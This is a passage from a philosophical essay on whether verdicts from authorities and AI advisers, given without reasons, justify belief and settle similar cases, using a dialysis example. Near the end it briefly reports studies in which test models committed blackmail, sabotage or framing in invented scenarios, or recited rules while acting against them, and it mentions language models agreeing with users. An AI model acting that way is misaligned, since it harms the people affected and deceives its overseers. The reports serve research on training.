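A distinction in Zagzebski's later work suggests why the colleague's report cannot make up the difference. Some reasons for belief are propositions that anyone can consider, such as test results. Others are a person's own states of mind, including emotions, when they indicate to her that something is true. The fact that a nurse felt pity is a reason of the public kind, and she can tell the doctor about it. But that fact does not work in the doctor's thinking as the pity itself works in the nurse's. Applied to testimony, this means that an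 authority can report her emotional reasons but cannot hand them over. (This application is also a reconstruction from the two papers, not her wording of the chapter.)

Psychopaths seem able to judge that an action is contemptible and remain unmoved, which counts against the claim that moral beliefs require the matching emotion. Zagzebski's defence of authority also seems to require that people can hold moral beliefs without the emotion, since otherwise they could take few of them on another's word. A more plausible claim is that emotion is one way people find out what matters morally, so a person who relies on testimony misses some of what supports the belief.

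Emotion also has a positive role in her case for authority. She argues in the book that people have the same kind of reason to trust their emotions as their other faculties, and that admiring someone can be a reason to trust her judgement. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, Zagzebski (2013) builds a theory of ethics and moral education on admiration for exemplary people. She writes in her summary that other people can aid moral understanding, and admiration may be one way they do so. A junior doctor who admires how a colleague sits down and listens to a frightened patient may come to see what the patient needs without being told.

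### A limit on testimony

Zagzebski still allows people to take moral beliefs on authority. In the same chapter, she argues that moral epistemic egoism, the view that a person should accept a moral belief only if she has worked it out for herself, is incoherent. Her two conditions concern whether a belief is justified, and a justified belief can be worth having without understanding.

Baril thinks that the second condition could nevertheless lead some people away from authority. Understanding the reasons for one's moral and religious beliefs, and reaching the beliefs through that understanding, may be an important part of living well. If so, the life that best survives a person's own reflection may be one in which she works out such matters herself. This is a good objection to settling all one's moral questions by asking. It has less force when a decision is urgent, because the doctor can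 take the adviser's word now and think about the reasons later. Christoph Jäger asks what she can then do with her own reasons, which preemption requires her to set aside.

### Jäger's Socratic alternative

Jäger's original paper on the book, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), contrasts preemption, which it calls "Hobbesian", with a "Socratic" approach. He begins with cases of agreement, such as a birdwatcher who thinks she sees a red cardinal and a passing ornithologist who confirms it. Preemption requires the birdwatcher to stop basing her belief on what she saw, even though she saw correctly. Jäger also doubts that people can stop relying on reasons they still consider good. According to Croce, Zagzebski answers that her theory concerns what is rational, whether or not people can always do it. She adds that the birdwatcher's own reasons contribute nothing,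 since the ornithologist missed nothing that the birdwatcher noticed.

Croce changes the example to show where this reply fails. A man who has lost his glasses hears what he takes to be a cardinal's song. His sister doesn't know the song, but she sees a bright red bird with a cardinal's markings. She is better placed to identify the bird, so she counts as the authority, but her evidence doesn't include his. He would be wrong to disregard the song. If her word alone makes it 90% likely that the bird is a cardinal, and the song is three times as likely to come from a cardinal as from another bird, the two together raise the probability to about 96%.

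The same can happen with a moral question. The adviser knows more ethics than the doctor, but only the doctor has heard Mr Hale say that his daughter handles all his post from the hospital. Even an authority who is generally superior may not have considered everything the other person knows.

Jäger's second argument is that a person who sets her reasons aside loses material she needs for understanding. He describes understanding as a grasp of how the elements of a complex whole are connected, which typically involves weighing the reasons for and against a view. He retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him and presumably arrived safely, but the instructor had given him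 no way to tell what was wrong with his calculations.

Jäger's alternative is a Socratic authority, who helps people weigh their own reasons properly. Like Plato's Socrates, she may not know the answer herself. Good teachers work this way because they want pupils to see where they went wrong and where they were right. A Socratic adviser might ask the doctor whether it would matter if Mr Hale had already told his daughter he was ill, and then whether it would matter if she had found out by opening his letters.

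This is a better account of how authorities help people understand, but it does not show that preemption prevents understanding. A student who has looked up the answer to a mathematics problem can believe it on the textbook's authority and still try to prove it, without basing her belief on the unfinished proof. Zagzebski can say the same about moral reasons, because she holds that preempted reasons remain in the person's mind. But the student still has to do the proof, and preemption does not help her do it.

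### Croce's authority of understanding

Michel Croce proposes to extend Zagzebski's account. He distinguishes an authority of belief, who supplies true beliefs, from an authority of understanding. He holds that a person is justified in treating someone as an authority of understanding if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to understand a subject better by believing what the authority believes than by working it out alone. One person may understand a subject better than another by connecting it with more things, seeing tighter connections within it, or better appreciating which facts matter.

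Croce's main example is a child who thinks that fish breathe by coming up to the surface once a night, when nobody is looking. His grandmother, who is not a zoologist, gives him a more sensible explanation, and he replaces his own with it. Croce takes this to show that even understanding can be preempted. He relies on Kenneth Boyd's distinction between the information needed for understanding and the grasp of how it fits together. Testimony can pass on only the information. But when the subject is easy enough for the hearer, making sense of the testimony already involves grasping the connections. Harder subjects require long effort and abilities that no speaker can transmit.

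Croce's argument weakens step 7 of the reconstruction, because it gives cases in which people come to understand something mainly by being told. It doesn't affect step 9, the claim about related cases, because that step concerns people who receive only the conclusion, and the grandmother also gives the child an explanation. It is hard to say how many moral questions are easy in Boyd's sense. A doctor with some experience needs only a sentence to see why Mr Hale should decide who knows about his illness, but she may take much longer to see why his dread of hospitals should count against extra months of life, however well the adviser explains it.

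Croce also objects that the Socratic model is too narrow, since it excludes the grandmother, who simply explains. His own account requires authorities to have "novice-oriented abilities". The most basic is sensitivity to what the other person needs, and the most demanding is Socrates' skill of leading people to an answer by asking them questions. So a physicist who never talks to students can be an expert without being an authority for anyone.

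### Keren's partial defence

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects Zagzebski's justification of it. He defends preemption by considering which complaints are fair. If Trevor says "Trust me" and his listener does, he cannot fairly complain that she failed to weigh all the evidence. Esther can make that complaint, because she laid the evidence before her listener. Trusting someone means giving up certain precautions, just as parents who trust a babysitter don't install hidden cameras.

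Keren thinks Raz's argument fails for beliefs because a believer has a third option, which is to suspend judgement. An investor has only two, since putting off the decision has the same result as keeping the shares. In the example of the 100 questions, a novice who suspends judgement whenever she disagrees with the expert has 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones. If she always followed the expert, she would have 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. So preemption does not give her the best chance of avoiding error.

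Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that the novice still does best to follow her in this. Croce replies that suspending judgement gives up too many true beliefs if truth and the avoidance of error matter equally. His reply can be made exact by giving each true belief one point, taking away *c* points for each false one, and counting suspended judgement as zero. Following the expert then scores 90 − 10*c*, and suspending judgement in disagreements scores 63 − 3*c*. Suspending judgement scores higher only if *c* is greater than 27/7, or about 3.9, so a false belief must be almost four times as bad as a true one is good. Keren is therefore right that preemption isn't always best, but on these figures the exception requires a strong aversion to error. Suspending judgement also helps less when a person has to act. The doctor can suspend judgement about the daughter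 but must still decide whether to tell her.

Another of Keren's objections matters more for the rationale. Suppose Al knows that he would probably get a certain question wrong, and that Sue, a second-year student, probably would too, though she is slightly more likely to get it right. This does not justify him in believing Sue. Zagzebski grants that her first condition is not sufficient in such cases. Keren proposes adding that the person who defers must be justified in thinking that the authority has good reasons for the belief. A government can create a reason to drive on the left by ordering people to do so, but an expert cannot create a reason to believe something. She can only let her own good reasons support another person's belief.

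On this view, a moral belief taken without its rationale can be well supported because the authority has the rationale. The doctor's belief about Mr Hale's daughter depends on reasons that only the adviser can state.

### Which conditions an AI system could meet

According to Baril, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities. Zagzebski explains that someone who knows better than I do has that knowledge before telling me anything, so an authority need not tell anyone anything. The dialysis tool, with its two-year record, can meet her first condition in the same way as a navigation system. The doctor could not compile a similar record for an AI system that gave moral advice, because she would have no independent list of correct answers to check it against.

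The second condition is easier for such a system to meet, perhaps too easy. A user might find that its moral advice regularly survives her reflection, but verdicts without reasons give her little to reflect on. A system that had learned to give answers its users like could also meet this condition without its advice being any more likely to be true.

The argument that leads up to the conditions is harder to apply. It starts from a person's trust in her own conscientious use of her faculties and extends that trust to others because they are like her. The dialysis tool has no eyes or emotions like the doctor's, and it does not reflect on whether it is doing its best to get the truth. So the doctor has no default reason to trust it and can rely only on its record. Jäger suggests that the authority of instruments and theories arguably derives from that of the people who produced them. If so,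 she would have to ask how conscientious the developers were.

Some of the conditions require more than reliability. Zagzebski agrees with McMyler that the most important kind of authority involves trust between people, in which one intentionally helps the other to govern herself by standards she accepts. She says this makes it stronger than a navigation system's authority. Whether an AI system can stand in that relation depends partly on whether its output is testimony. Keren's condition is also hard for an AI system to meet. If the tool's output for Mrs Brandt depended mainly on how often she had been in hospital, her doctor would have a reliable indicator, but the tool would not have the reasons that make dialysis right for her, so it could not lend their support to the doctor's belief.

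Croce's and Jäger's conditions concern what an authority does for the person who consults it. A screen that shows every user the same words, "offer dialysis", does not adapt to what any of them needs. A conversational system that changed its explanation after a doctor's question would come closer to meeting the conditions. It might do best in the Socratic role, which, as Croce points out, does not require the other person to defer to an authority or even recognise one. If the system asked the doctor what she would offer Mr Hale if his heart were strong, she could learn from working out her answer without having to trust the system.

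## Why a verdict without reasons does not settle similar cases

Zagzebski's argument, as reconstructed, is that a moral belief taken on authority does not by itself support judgements about related cases. A more general argument needs only the idea of similarity and applies to any source, and to factual as well as moral questions.

Any two patients are alike in many ways. Mrs Brandt and Mr Hale have similar kidney results, and they may also have the same blood group and live in the same street. If they are alike in every way that affects whether dialysis is right, then it is right for both or for neither. But the doctor can apply this principle only if she knows which similarities matter, and the verdict "offer dialysis" does not include that information. The claim is that a correct verdict without reasons does not by itself settle a different case, because it leaves open whether the difference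 matters.

The words "by itself" limit the claim. The doctor knows some medicine, so she can tell without help that a patient's street is irrelevant, and she may be right to treat the verdict on Mrs Brandt as some evidence about patients who resemble her. But she can't learn from the verdict which resemblances matter, and she needs to know this to have the abilities on Hills's list that concern similar cases.

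### Sixteen rules that fit the same four verdicts

Suppose that for a hypothetical tool only three yes-or-no features of a patient could matter: whether she is under 75, whether she wants the treatment and whether she is diabetic. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patient profiles. A rule assigns "offer" or "do not offer" to each profile, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The verdict on Mrs Brandt, who is 71, wants dialysis and (let us say) is not diabetic, excludes half of them. Verdicts on three more profiles would each halve the number again, leaving 16.

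| Under 75 | Wants treatment | Diabetic | Verdict | If only age decides | If only the wish decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | offer | offer | offer |
| yes | yes | yes | offer | offer | offer |
| no | no | no | do not offer | do not offer | do not offer |
| no | no | yes | do not offer | do not offer | do not offer |
| yes | no | no | not seen | offer | do not offer |
| yes | no | yes | not seen | offer | do not offer |
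| no | yes | no | not seen | do not offer | offer |
| no | yes | yes | not seen | do not offer | offer |

The 16 remaining rules cover every way of assigning "offer" or "do not offer" to the four unseen profiles. For each of those profiles, eight rules give "offer" and eight give "do not offer". If the doctor considered all 16 rules equally likely, she could do no better than chance for any patient with a new profile.

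She has no reason to consider the 16 rules equally likely. One of them, for example, offers dialysis to patients over 75 who want it only if they are also diabetic, which would be odd. If she assumes that diabetes makes no difference, four rules remain: offer if the patient is under 75, offer if the patient wants treatment, offer only if both are true, and offer if either is true. For every unseen profile, two of these rules still lead to an offer and two do not.

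Suppose the doctor further assumes that a single feature decides every case. That feature cannot be diabetes, because diabetic patients received both verdicts. "Under 75" and "wants treatment" each fit all four verdicts, but they imply opposite verdicts for all four unseen profiles. Mr Hale has one of those profiles if he is 74 and, having heard what dialysis involves, does not want it. The doctor would then have no answer for him, even with four correct verdicts and a very strong simplifying assumption. If someone had added "because she wants it" to the verdict on Mrs Brandt, that reason and the assumption together would have settled all four unseen profiles.

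### Learning from many verdicts

People do learn from unexplained examples. Children learn to recognise dogs this way, and a doctor who had seen the tool's verdicts on a thousand patients would surely pick up a pattern.

Seeing more of the tool's verdicts might show the doctor which rule it follows, but only if the patients were varied enough. The verdicts on a thousand more patients with the four profiles she has already seen would still fit all 16 rules, whereas the verdict on one 80-year-old who wants treatment would show whether the tool goes by age or by the patient's wish. Such patients may be rare, because features tend to go together. Suppose 95 in every 100 patients have one of the four familiar profiles. A doctor who had settled on the wrong one of the two simple rules would agree with the tool about all 95, which would seem to confirm her rule, but she would be wrong about the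 other five.

The problem grows with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 profiles, and verdicts on 1,000 of them would leave 24 undecided, so almost 17 million rules would still fit. In practice, nobody considers most of these rules, because people already have assumptions about which features could matter. A doctor gets hers from physiology and from talking to patients. If she learns when to offer dialysis by watching the tool, she has supplied some of the missing reasons from what she already knew.

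Machine-learning systems are a good test of this reply, since they can learn from far more verdicts than any doctor will see. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which developers keep back for testing and which contains the same kind of cases as the training data. These models may still behave very differently on other kinds of cases.

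In one example, they trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data were records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The models used three types of neural network, each trained with five random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of training. All 15 models performed almost equally well on held-out records, scoring between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well a model finds true cases with few false alarms.

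D'Amour and colleagues then altered the test records by shifting the recorded times and removing blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Hospital staff usually measure creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, routinely in the morning, and they take extra samples at other times from patients who need closer watching. The hour of a blood test is therefore largely a proxy. It correlates with kidney trouble in past records but is not itself a reason to expect any. After the changes, the models' scores fell and varied more between models. Many decisions were reversed in two models that differed only in their seed, but the reversals in each model were mostly for different patients or at different times.

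Identically trained models relied on the proxy to different extents, so the training data had not settled whether a model must use it, much as the four verdicts do not settle whether age or the wish decides. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary records. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers need further criteria for choosing among equally accurate models, and mention explanations as one promising way to express them.

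That study is six years old, but newer systems show the same pattern. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of clear recorded speech, changing only the random seed. The six versions' error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech of the same kind but by 8.57 points on a more varied public collection, where the version that had done best on the familiar speech did worst. Increasing the clear speech from 100 to 460 hours widened the spread between versions. Using 960 hours that included more difficult recordings narrowed the spread but did not eliminate it, though Ginjala and colleagues could not tell how much of the narrowing came from variety and how much from quantity. The results fit the worked example, in which more verdicts on familiar profiles do not exclude any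 rules.

### Asking the system again

The doctor could avoid the difficulty by consulting the tool about every patient. This is sensible if the system is always available and reliable for every case its user will meet. Few people who drive by satellite navigation need to know how to plan the route themselves. But the policy does not rebut the claim, because the doctor would still need a second verdict to settle Mr Hale's case.

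It also fails when she cannot reach the tool, as at the clinic. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai call this decoupling in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*. They argue that someone who has received only recommendations from an artificial moral adviser, an AI system that helps people with moral decisions, will be no better at deciding once she loses access to it. It takes experiments to find out whether relying on such a system also makes people worse at deciding than they were before.

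Even when the tool is available, the doctor faces a less obvious difficulty. She trusts it because its recommendations worked out for the patients she followed up. To trust it for Mr Hale, she has to assume that he resembles those patients in whatever respects affect its accuracy. If nearly all of them had strong hearts, she can't tell from the record alone whether his weak heart matters. Deciding whether to ask the tool again therefore raises the same problem as extending its verdict on Mrs Brandt.

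A different tool with an equally good record might also give a different answer. Models that are about equally accurate at a task form what researchers call a Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports earlier work by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, who found that predictions differ most between such models for cases near the boundary between two decisions, and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. Doctors are also most likely to want advice about patients near the boundary.

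One partial remedy is to measure the variation. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a paper on predicting reoffending, uses a measure called self-consistency, which is how stable the prediction for a case remains when developers repeat the same training procedure on different samples of equal size. If 19 of 20 retrained versions of the dialysis tool gave "offer" for Mr Hale, the doctor would have more reason to rely on the answer than if only 11 did. She would know how much the verdict depended on the particular sample used for training, although all 20 versions could still share a mistake.

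### Experts who cannot state their reasons

A nurse who has worked with dialysis patients for twenty years may look at a man in the waiting room and say that he will not cope with the treatment. When asked why, she can only say that she has seen it before. If she is usually right, the doctor would be foolish to ignore her. Expertise that people cannot put into words is called tacit. Since good nurses often cannot give reasons for their judgments, it seems unfair to demand reasons from software.

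The claim about similar cases does not require a verdict to come with reasons. It is about the person who receives the verdict, whether from a nurse or an AI tool. A doctor who only took the nurse's word about one patient cannot judge the next man in the waiting room, even though the nurse can.

Tacit expertise does rule out one version of the claim, that people can judge similar cases only if they can state their reasons. The nurse lacks one of Hills's abilities, explaining her verdict in her own words, but she has much of another, because she reaches the right conclusion about new patients. She has a trained sensitivity to what matters, which the doctor lacks.

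Wood and Rebera (2026) base their case for human oversight on this sensitivity in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. Drawing mainly on military examples, they argue that a person of good character and experience sees what a situation requires and needs explicit rules only in exceptional cases. A targeting system might correctly identify combatants whom soldiers may lawfully attack but miss a reason to doubt that they should. Wood and Rebera add that if such human abilities could be codified, engineers could, and probably would, code them into machines. This argument is weak against the systems they have in mind, because a neural network also learns from examples, as the nurse did, and nobody writes out its rules. A machine might therefore be able to acquire something like her skill even though the skill is hard to put into words, but this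 gives no reason to think that any particular machine has.

An expert who cannot state her reasons can still answer questions about variations, such as whether the man would cope if he lived with his daughter or were ten years younger. In the worked example, one such question shows whether the verdict depends on age or the wish, and four questions, one for each unseen profile, eliminate all but one of the 16 rules. The doctor could test the tool the same way by altering a patient's record and watching the output. But she would be learning the tool's rule, which helps her with real patients only to the extent that it reflects what matters for them.

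### Reasons that change from case to case

Moral particularists deny that moral judgement consists in applying principles. They think a reason for an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against the action. Wood and Rebera attribute one version of this view to the philosopher John McDowell, on which a virtuous person sees what a situation calls for in a way that resists systematic formulation. Mrs Brandt's wish for more time is a good reason to offer her dialysis. If another patient wanted dialysis only because he believed that a month of it would cure him, his wish would count for much less. If the weight of a reason can change like this, the reasons for the verdict on Mrs Brandt may help the doctor with similar cases no more than the verdict alone would.

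Particularism makes the bare verdict look even less useful. In 12 of the 16 rules that fit the four verdicts, age or the wish counts differently in diabetic patients. The doctor narrowed the 16 rules to four by assuming that diabetes makes no difference. A particularist would say that she cannot assume this in advance, so she would have to leave all 16 open.

Particularists mainly object to the idea that a stated reason will settle the next case, and here they have a point. In an example from Karen Jones, which Hills quotes, Peter is sincerely opposed to sexism and racism but bad at recognising them. He spots glaring instances, and sometimes sees a subtler one after someone explains why it is sexist, but the explanation doesn't equip him to recognise the next subtle case. He needs practice in noticing the relevant features, and Jones thinks that until he has it, he should be willing to take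 the women's word about such cases.

But the explanations did help with the cases they were about. Peter had the most trouble where he had only the women's verdict and could not see their reasons at all. An explanation at least gives him something he can learn to look for, such as who gets interrupted in a meeting, even if an interruption is sometimes innocent. Particularism therefore gives a reason to doubt that explanations are enough, but it doesn't suggest that people can do as well without them.

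### Reasons that hold other things being equal

Even if particularism is false, most reasons come with an unspoken condition. Dialysis is right for a patient retaining fluid that drugs no longer remove, other things being equal. For Mr Hale they are not equal, because he has a weak heart. How much a stated reason settles therefore depends on how the doctor should read it.

Suppose we no longer assume that a single feature decides, and a specialist explains the verdict on Mrs Brandt by saying "because she wants it". If this means that wanting treatment is always enough for an offer, the doctor can fill in the two unseen profiles of patients over 75 who want it, which reduces the 16 rules to four. The profiles of younger patients who do not want treatment remain open until someone also explains the refusals. If the explanation is that not wanting treatment is always enough for "do not offer",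 only one rule is left.

The specialist may instead mean only that a wish for treatment counts in favour of offering it. That excludes none of the 16 rules, because under every one of them, changing a patient from not wanting treatment to wanting it never turns an "offer" into a "do not offer". A reason this weak adds nothing to what the doctor could already infer about new profiles from the four verdicts.

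In practice people usually mean something between the two: the wish is enough unless something defeats it. If an 80-year-old wants dialysis, the doctor can then ask whether being over 75 defeats the wish. Her medical knowledge may help her answer, for example if she knows that age matters mostly because older patients tend to be frail, and this one is not. Given only the verdict, she would first have had to find out that the wish was what mattered. A hedged reason therefore settles a similar case only for someone who knows a lot about what could defeat it, and an explanation is more useful if it mentions likely exceptions.

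### Giving models the reasons as well as the examples

Recent experiments on language models closely resemble the worked example, because researchers train the models on the same examples with different reasons, or with none. The experiments test whether a stated reason can settle what the examples leave open. They do not measure what people learn, since training a network on text differs from advising a person.

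In one experiment, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained two models on the same set of cheese preferences. They had first trained one model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a summary of the work, reports that models with identical later training can generalise to different values, depending on the explanation they receive first. The cheese preferences, like the four verdicts, fit two rationales equally well.

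De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a simpler behaviour. They trained a small model on mathematics answers that ended with the result in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. The model boxed 10.3% of its answers when trained on the examples alone, and 94.5% when every training answer also began with a sentence stating that the writer always boxes the final answer. This is only limited support for stating the reason, because a sentence with no mention of boxes produced 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for that. The sentence about boxing is also a policy and hardly a reason, since it states how far the behaviour should extend, which the examples had left open.

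Anthropic has found a similar difference in more serious behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a model in invented situations that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%, while training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. These results come from a developer testing its own model. The researchers also used additional instructions to produce the second set of responses, so the two sets may have differed in other ways too.

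*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a more sceptical test, in which models chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit favoured different ships, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The examples were consistent with both rules, so the documents determined which one the models followed.

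The effect was fragile, however. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following in the first group fell to 13% and profit-seeking in the second to 46%. Such a small change could have this effect because only those 164 examples bore on the choice between the two motives, just as only an unfamiliar profile could distinguish between age and the wish. The result shows that a few relevant examples can outweigh a great deal of explanation.

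Baines and colleagues also tested the models on rules they had read about but not practised in the final training, which covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in the smaller. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them.

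A model could also know the charter without being guided by it. The models that had switched to profit after the 164 examples still recalled its clauses and endorsed them in conversation about as well as the models that had not switched. Another experiment rewarded a model for correct choices instead of showing it examples. That model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then picked the more profitable ship. It was in much the same position as the medical student who had only memorised the reason for Mrs Brandt's dialysis.

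## Whether an AI system can testify, and whether it can impart understanding

Suppose the hospital connects its dialysis tool to a language model so that the doctor can type questions about a recommendation. She asks why Mrs Brandt should have dialysis, and the answer on the screen is that Mrs Brandt's body is holding fluid that drugs no longer remove. We can ask whether the system has told her this, as a colleague might have, and whether she can come to understand the decision by reading it. The two questions can have different answers. A friend who says only that eating meat is wrong gives testimony but doesn't help anyone see why. An X-ray can help a student understand why a patient is short of breath, although nobody would call it testimony.

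### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that no machine can testify. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who asserts something commits herself to defending it if challenged and to accepting what follows from it. If she asserts that a wire is pure copper, she must also grant that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Some of these commitments concern action. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire has not made that claim, because the child has no idea that it is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run.

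The argument then runs:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which one is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything.
4. Nothing counts as testimony unless someone asserts it.
5. So the outputs of machines are not testimony.

Most philosophers who write about the ethics of AI accept the second premise, for various reasons. Sparrow and Flenady accept it because they think holding someone responsible makes sense only if she could feel remorse, and people tell remorse from irritation by faces and tones of voice. They doubt that anyone could say what it would mean for something that looks like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They admit that this is controversial, but the argument would work just as well with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

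The name "testimony gap" resembles that of an older problem, the responsibility gap. If a machine that cannot be responsible causes harm, either a person is responsible, perhaps one who could not have prevented it, or nobody is. Sparrow and Flenady see the same choice for a machine's output. Either a person vouches for it, perhaps without being able to check it, or it is worthless as evidence.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. A six-year-old can tell her father that the hospital rang, although nobody would hold her fully responsible for getting it wrong. Defenders could reply that she is learning to answer for her words, since her father will correct her and expect more care next time. But then the premise requires only a modest kind of answerability, and it is less obvious that no machine could have it.

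Sparrow and Flenady anticipate the objection that language models can already trace what follows from a claim. They reply that ChatGPT can report that whatever is red is coloured, but cannot stop at a red light or take responsibility for failing to stop. The point about stopping is weak because engineers can connect a model to a car's brakes. That leaves responsibility, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise.

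### Who answers for the output

Brandom also imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. But the parrot has not described anything, and Brandom compares it to a measuring instrument. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks. The doctor may infer from "offer dialysis", together with the tool's record, that dialysis is probably right for Mrs Brandt, but the doctor must then defend that claim herself. If Mrs Brandt's family asks her to justify it, "the machine said so" is at most an excuse, but she can cite the two years of follow-up as a reason for relying on the tool.

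This makes the testimony gap less drastic than it first sounds. Sparrow and Flenady do not require anyone to explain how a machine works before relying on it, though they write that its outputs alone give no reason for belief. It may be enough that someone whose peers respect her judgement has seen it perform reliably over time. The doctor has done that, so their argument does not show that she lacks the knowledge she seemed to have. It makes her, or whoever else vouches for the tool, answerable for the claim.

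On this account, few people notice the gap because a manufacturer, a regulator or a hospital has usually vouched for a system before its users see it. Vouching is never final, and Sparrow and Flenady compare it to a judge's ruling, which later judges may overturn. Vouching also covers more than accuracy. A police force that uses predictions to justify arrests in a neighbourhood it has long over-policed must defend that use, even if the predictions are reliable.

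A hospital could easily abuse this arrangement. It might require a nurse to sign every recommendation, so that someone is responsible on paper, but give her no way to check it. She would then have to answer for claims she had no grounds to make.

### Reliable statements without belief

On Jennifer Lackey's account of testimony, a hearer needs the speaker's statement to be reliable, whatever the speaker believes. Her best-known example is Stella, a creationist who teaches her pupils the theory of evolution accurately because that is her job. The pupils seem to learn that humans evolved, although Stella does not believe it and so does not know it.

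Baggio extends this reasoning to AI in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*. If Stella's disbelief does not stop her pupils from knowing, then an AI system's lack of beliefs does not by itself stop its users from knowing. This is persuasive as a claim about knowledge, but it does not answer Sparrow and Flenady, because Stella can be answerable for what she teaches without believing it. For example, a parent who finds a mistake in her lesson can complain to her.

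Baggio also argues more directly that AI systems might testify. He considers three conditions that philosophers have placed on testifying: the speaker intends to testify, others can assess her by some norm, and she takes part in relations of trust. Several philosophers reject the conditions about intention and trust, so he concentrates on assessment. He argues that a heart can be assessed by whether it pumps blood, and does so reliably, even though it represents no rules. In the same way, a medical AI system can be assessed by whether it produces accurate information consistently and to specification. Baggio concludes that there is no good reason to rule out such systems as possible testifiers.

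The comparison would also make every thermometer a candidate witness, since thermometers can work well or badly too. A defender of AI testimony needs some further condition that language models meet and thermometers do not, such as conveying information through the meaning of sentences. Lackey's hearer-based sense of testimony comes close to supplying one. To that extent the dispute is about how to use the word "testimony", but neither use settles who is accountable for a mistake.

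Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, denies that AI systems literally testify, because most accounts of testimony require a communicative intention, which present systems probably lack. He still suggests modelling them as testifiers, as scientists study one thing by analogy with another while keeping a list of the differences. For example, someone choosing between two AI systems that disagree can start from what philosophers have written about choosing between two experts who disagree. This approach is practical because it doesn't require a theory of machine minds. But its results are only as good as the list of differences, which should include language models' tendency to agree with their users.

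### Deferring to experts one cannot follow

Bell's example of this reasoning is Amber Ross's *AI and the expert* (2022), which starts from the fact that laypeople constantly rely on reasoning they cannot follow. A family leaves home because meteorologists forecast a hurricane, and a patient relies on her doctor even though she would need similar training to follow the doctor's reasoning completely. Ross argues that if deferring to such experts is responsible, an AI system's opacity cannot always be a reason to refuse its verdicts. People want transparency largely because it helps them decide what to trust, and there may be other ways to decide.

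She adapts the conditions for deference from the philosopher John Hardwig. He held that a layperson who has not done an expert's research, and could not even assess it, may still have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. Ross's versions for an opaque AI system used where people's welfare is at stake are:

- neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale on which the opaque system will do it;
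- transparent models could not in practice do the task;
- nobody can explain the opaque system satisfactorily in the time available.

These conditions are stricter than the comparison with experts suggests. The dialysis tool probably fails the first one, because kidney specialists already decide who should have dialysis, and one hospital has a manageable number of such patients. A system that searched a whole country's records for early signs of kidney failure would be more likely to meet it. Ross accepts that many opaque systems already in use would fail the conditions.

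In Hardwig's account, the layperson has reason to think that the expert has good *reasons*, while the doctor has reason to think only that the tool's recommendations usually work out. The conditions do not capture this difference. Ross replies, in effect, that trust in experts depends on institutions that verify their competence, such as licensing boards, rather than on faith in their good character, so similar institutions could verify AI systems. This is a good answer about when to rely on a system. But an examiner can ask a medical student for her reasons as well as her diagnosis, and so get some idea of how she will handle cases that were not in the exam. A test that scores only an opaque system's outputs does not provide this information.

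In Ross's account, trust takes the place of understanding, and someone who understood enough would no longer need to trust. She does not claim that deference brings understanding, so the comparison can support the doctor's decision to follow the tool even though the doctor still cannot judge Mr Hale's case.

### Outputs as instrument readings

If AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks, the doctor could treat them as she treats a thermometer's readings. She would ask how often they had been right and under what conditions, not whether anyone had told her anything. This approach suits the dialysis tool, which answers one question in a fixed form and has a record she can check.

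It suits the language model less well, because the model can produce sentences on almost any subject, and a good record on one subject may be little evidence of reliability on another. The two-year record covers the tool's recommendations but none of the explanations that the model now attaches to them. If the recommendations were right 95 times in 100 and the explanations only 70 times, no one could tell from the existing record. Someone would have to check a sample of the explanations separately.

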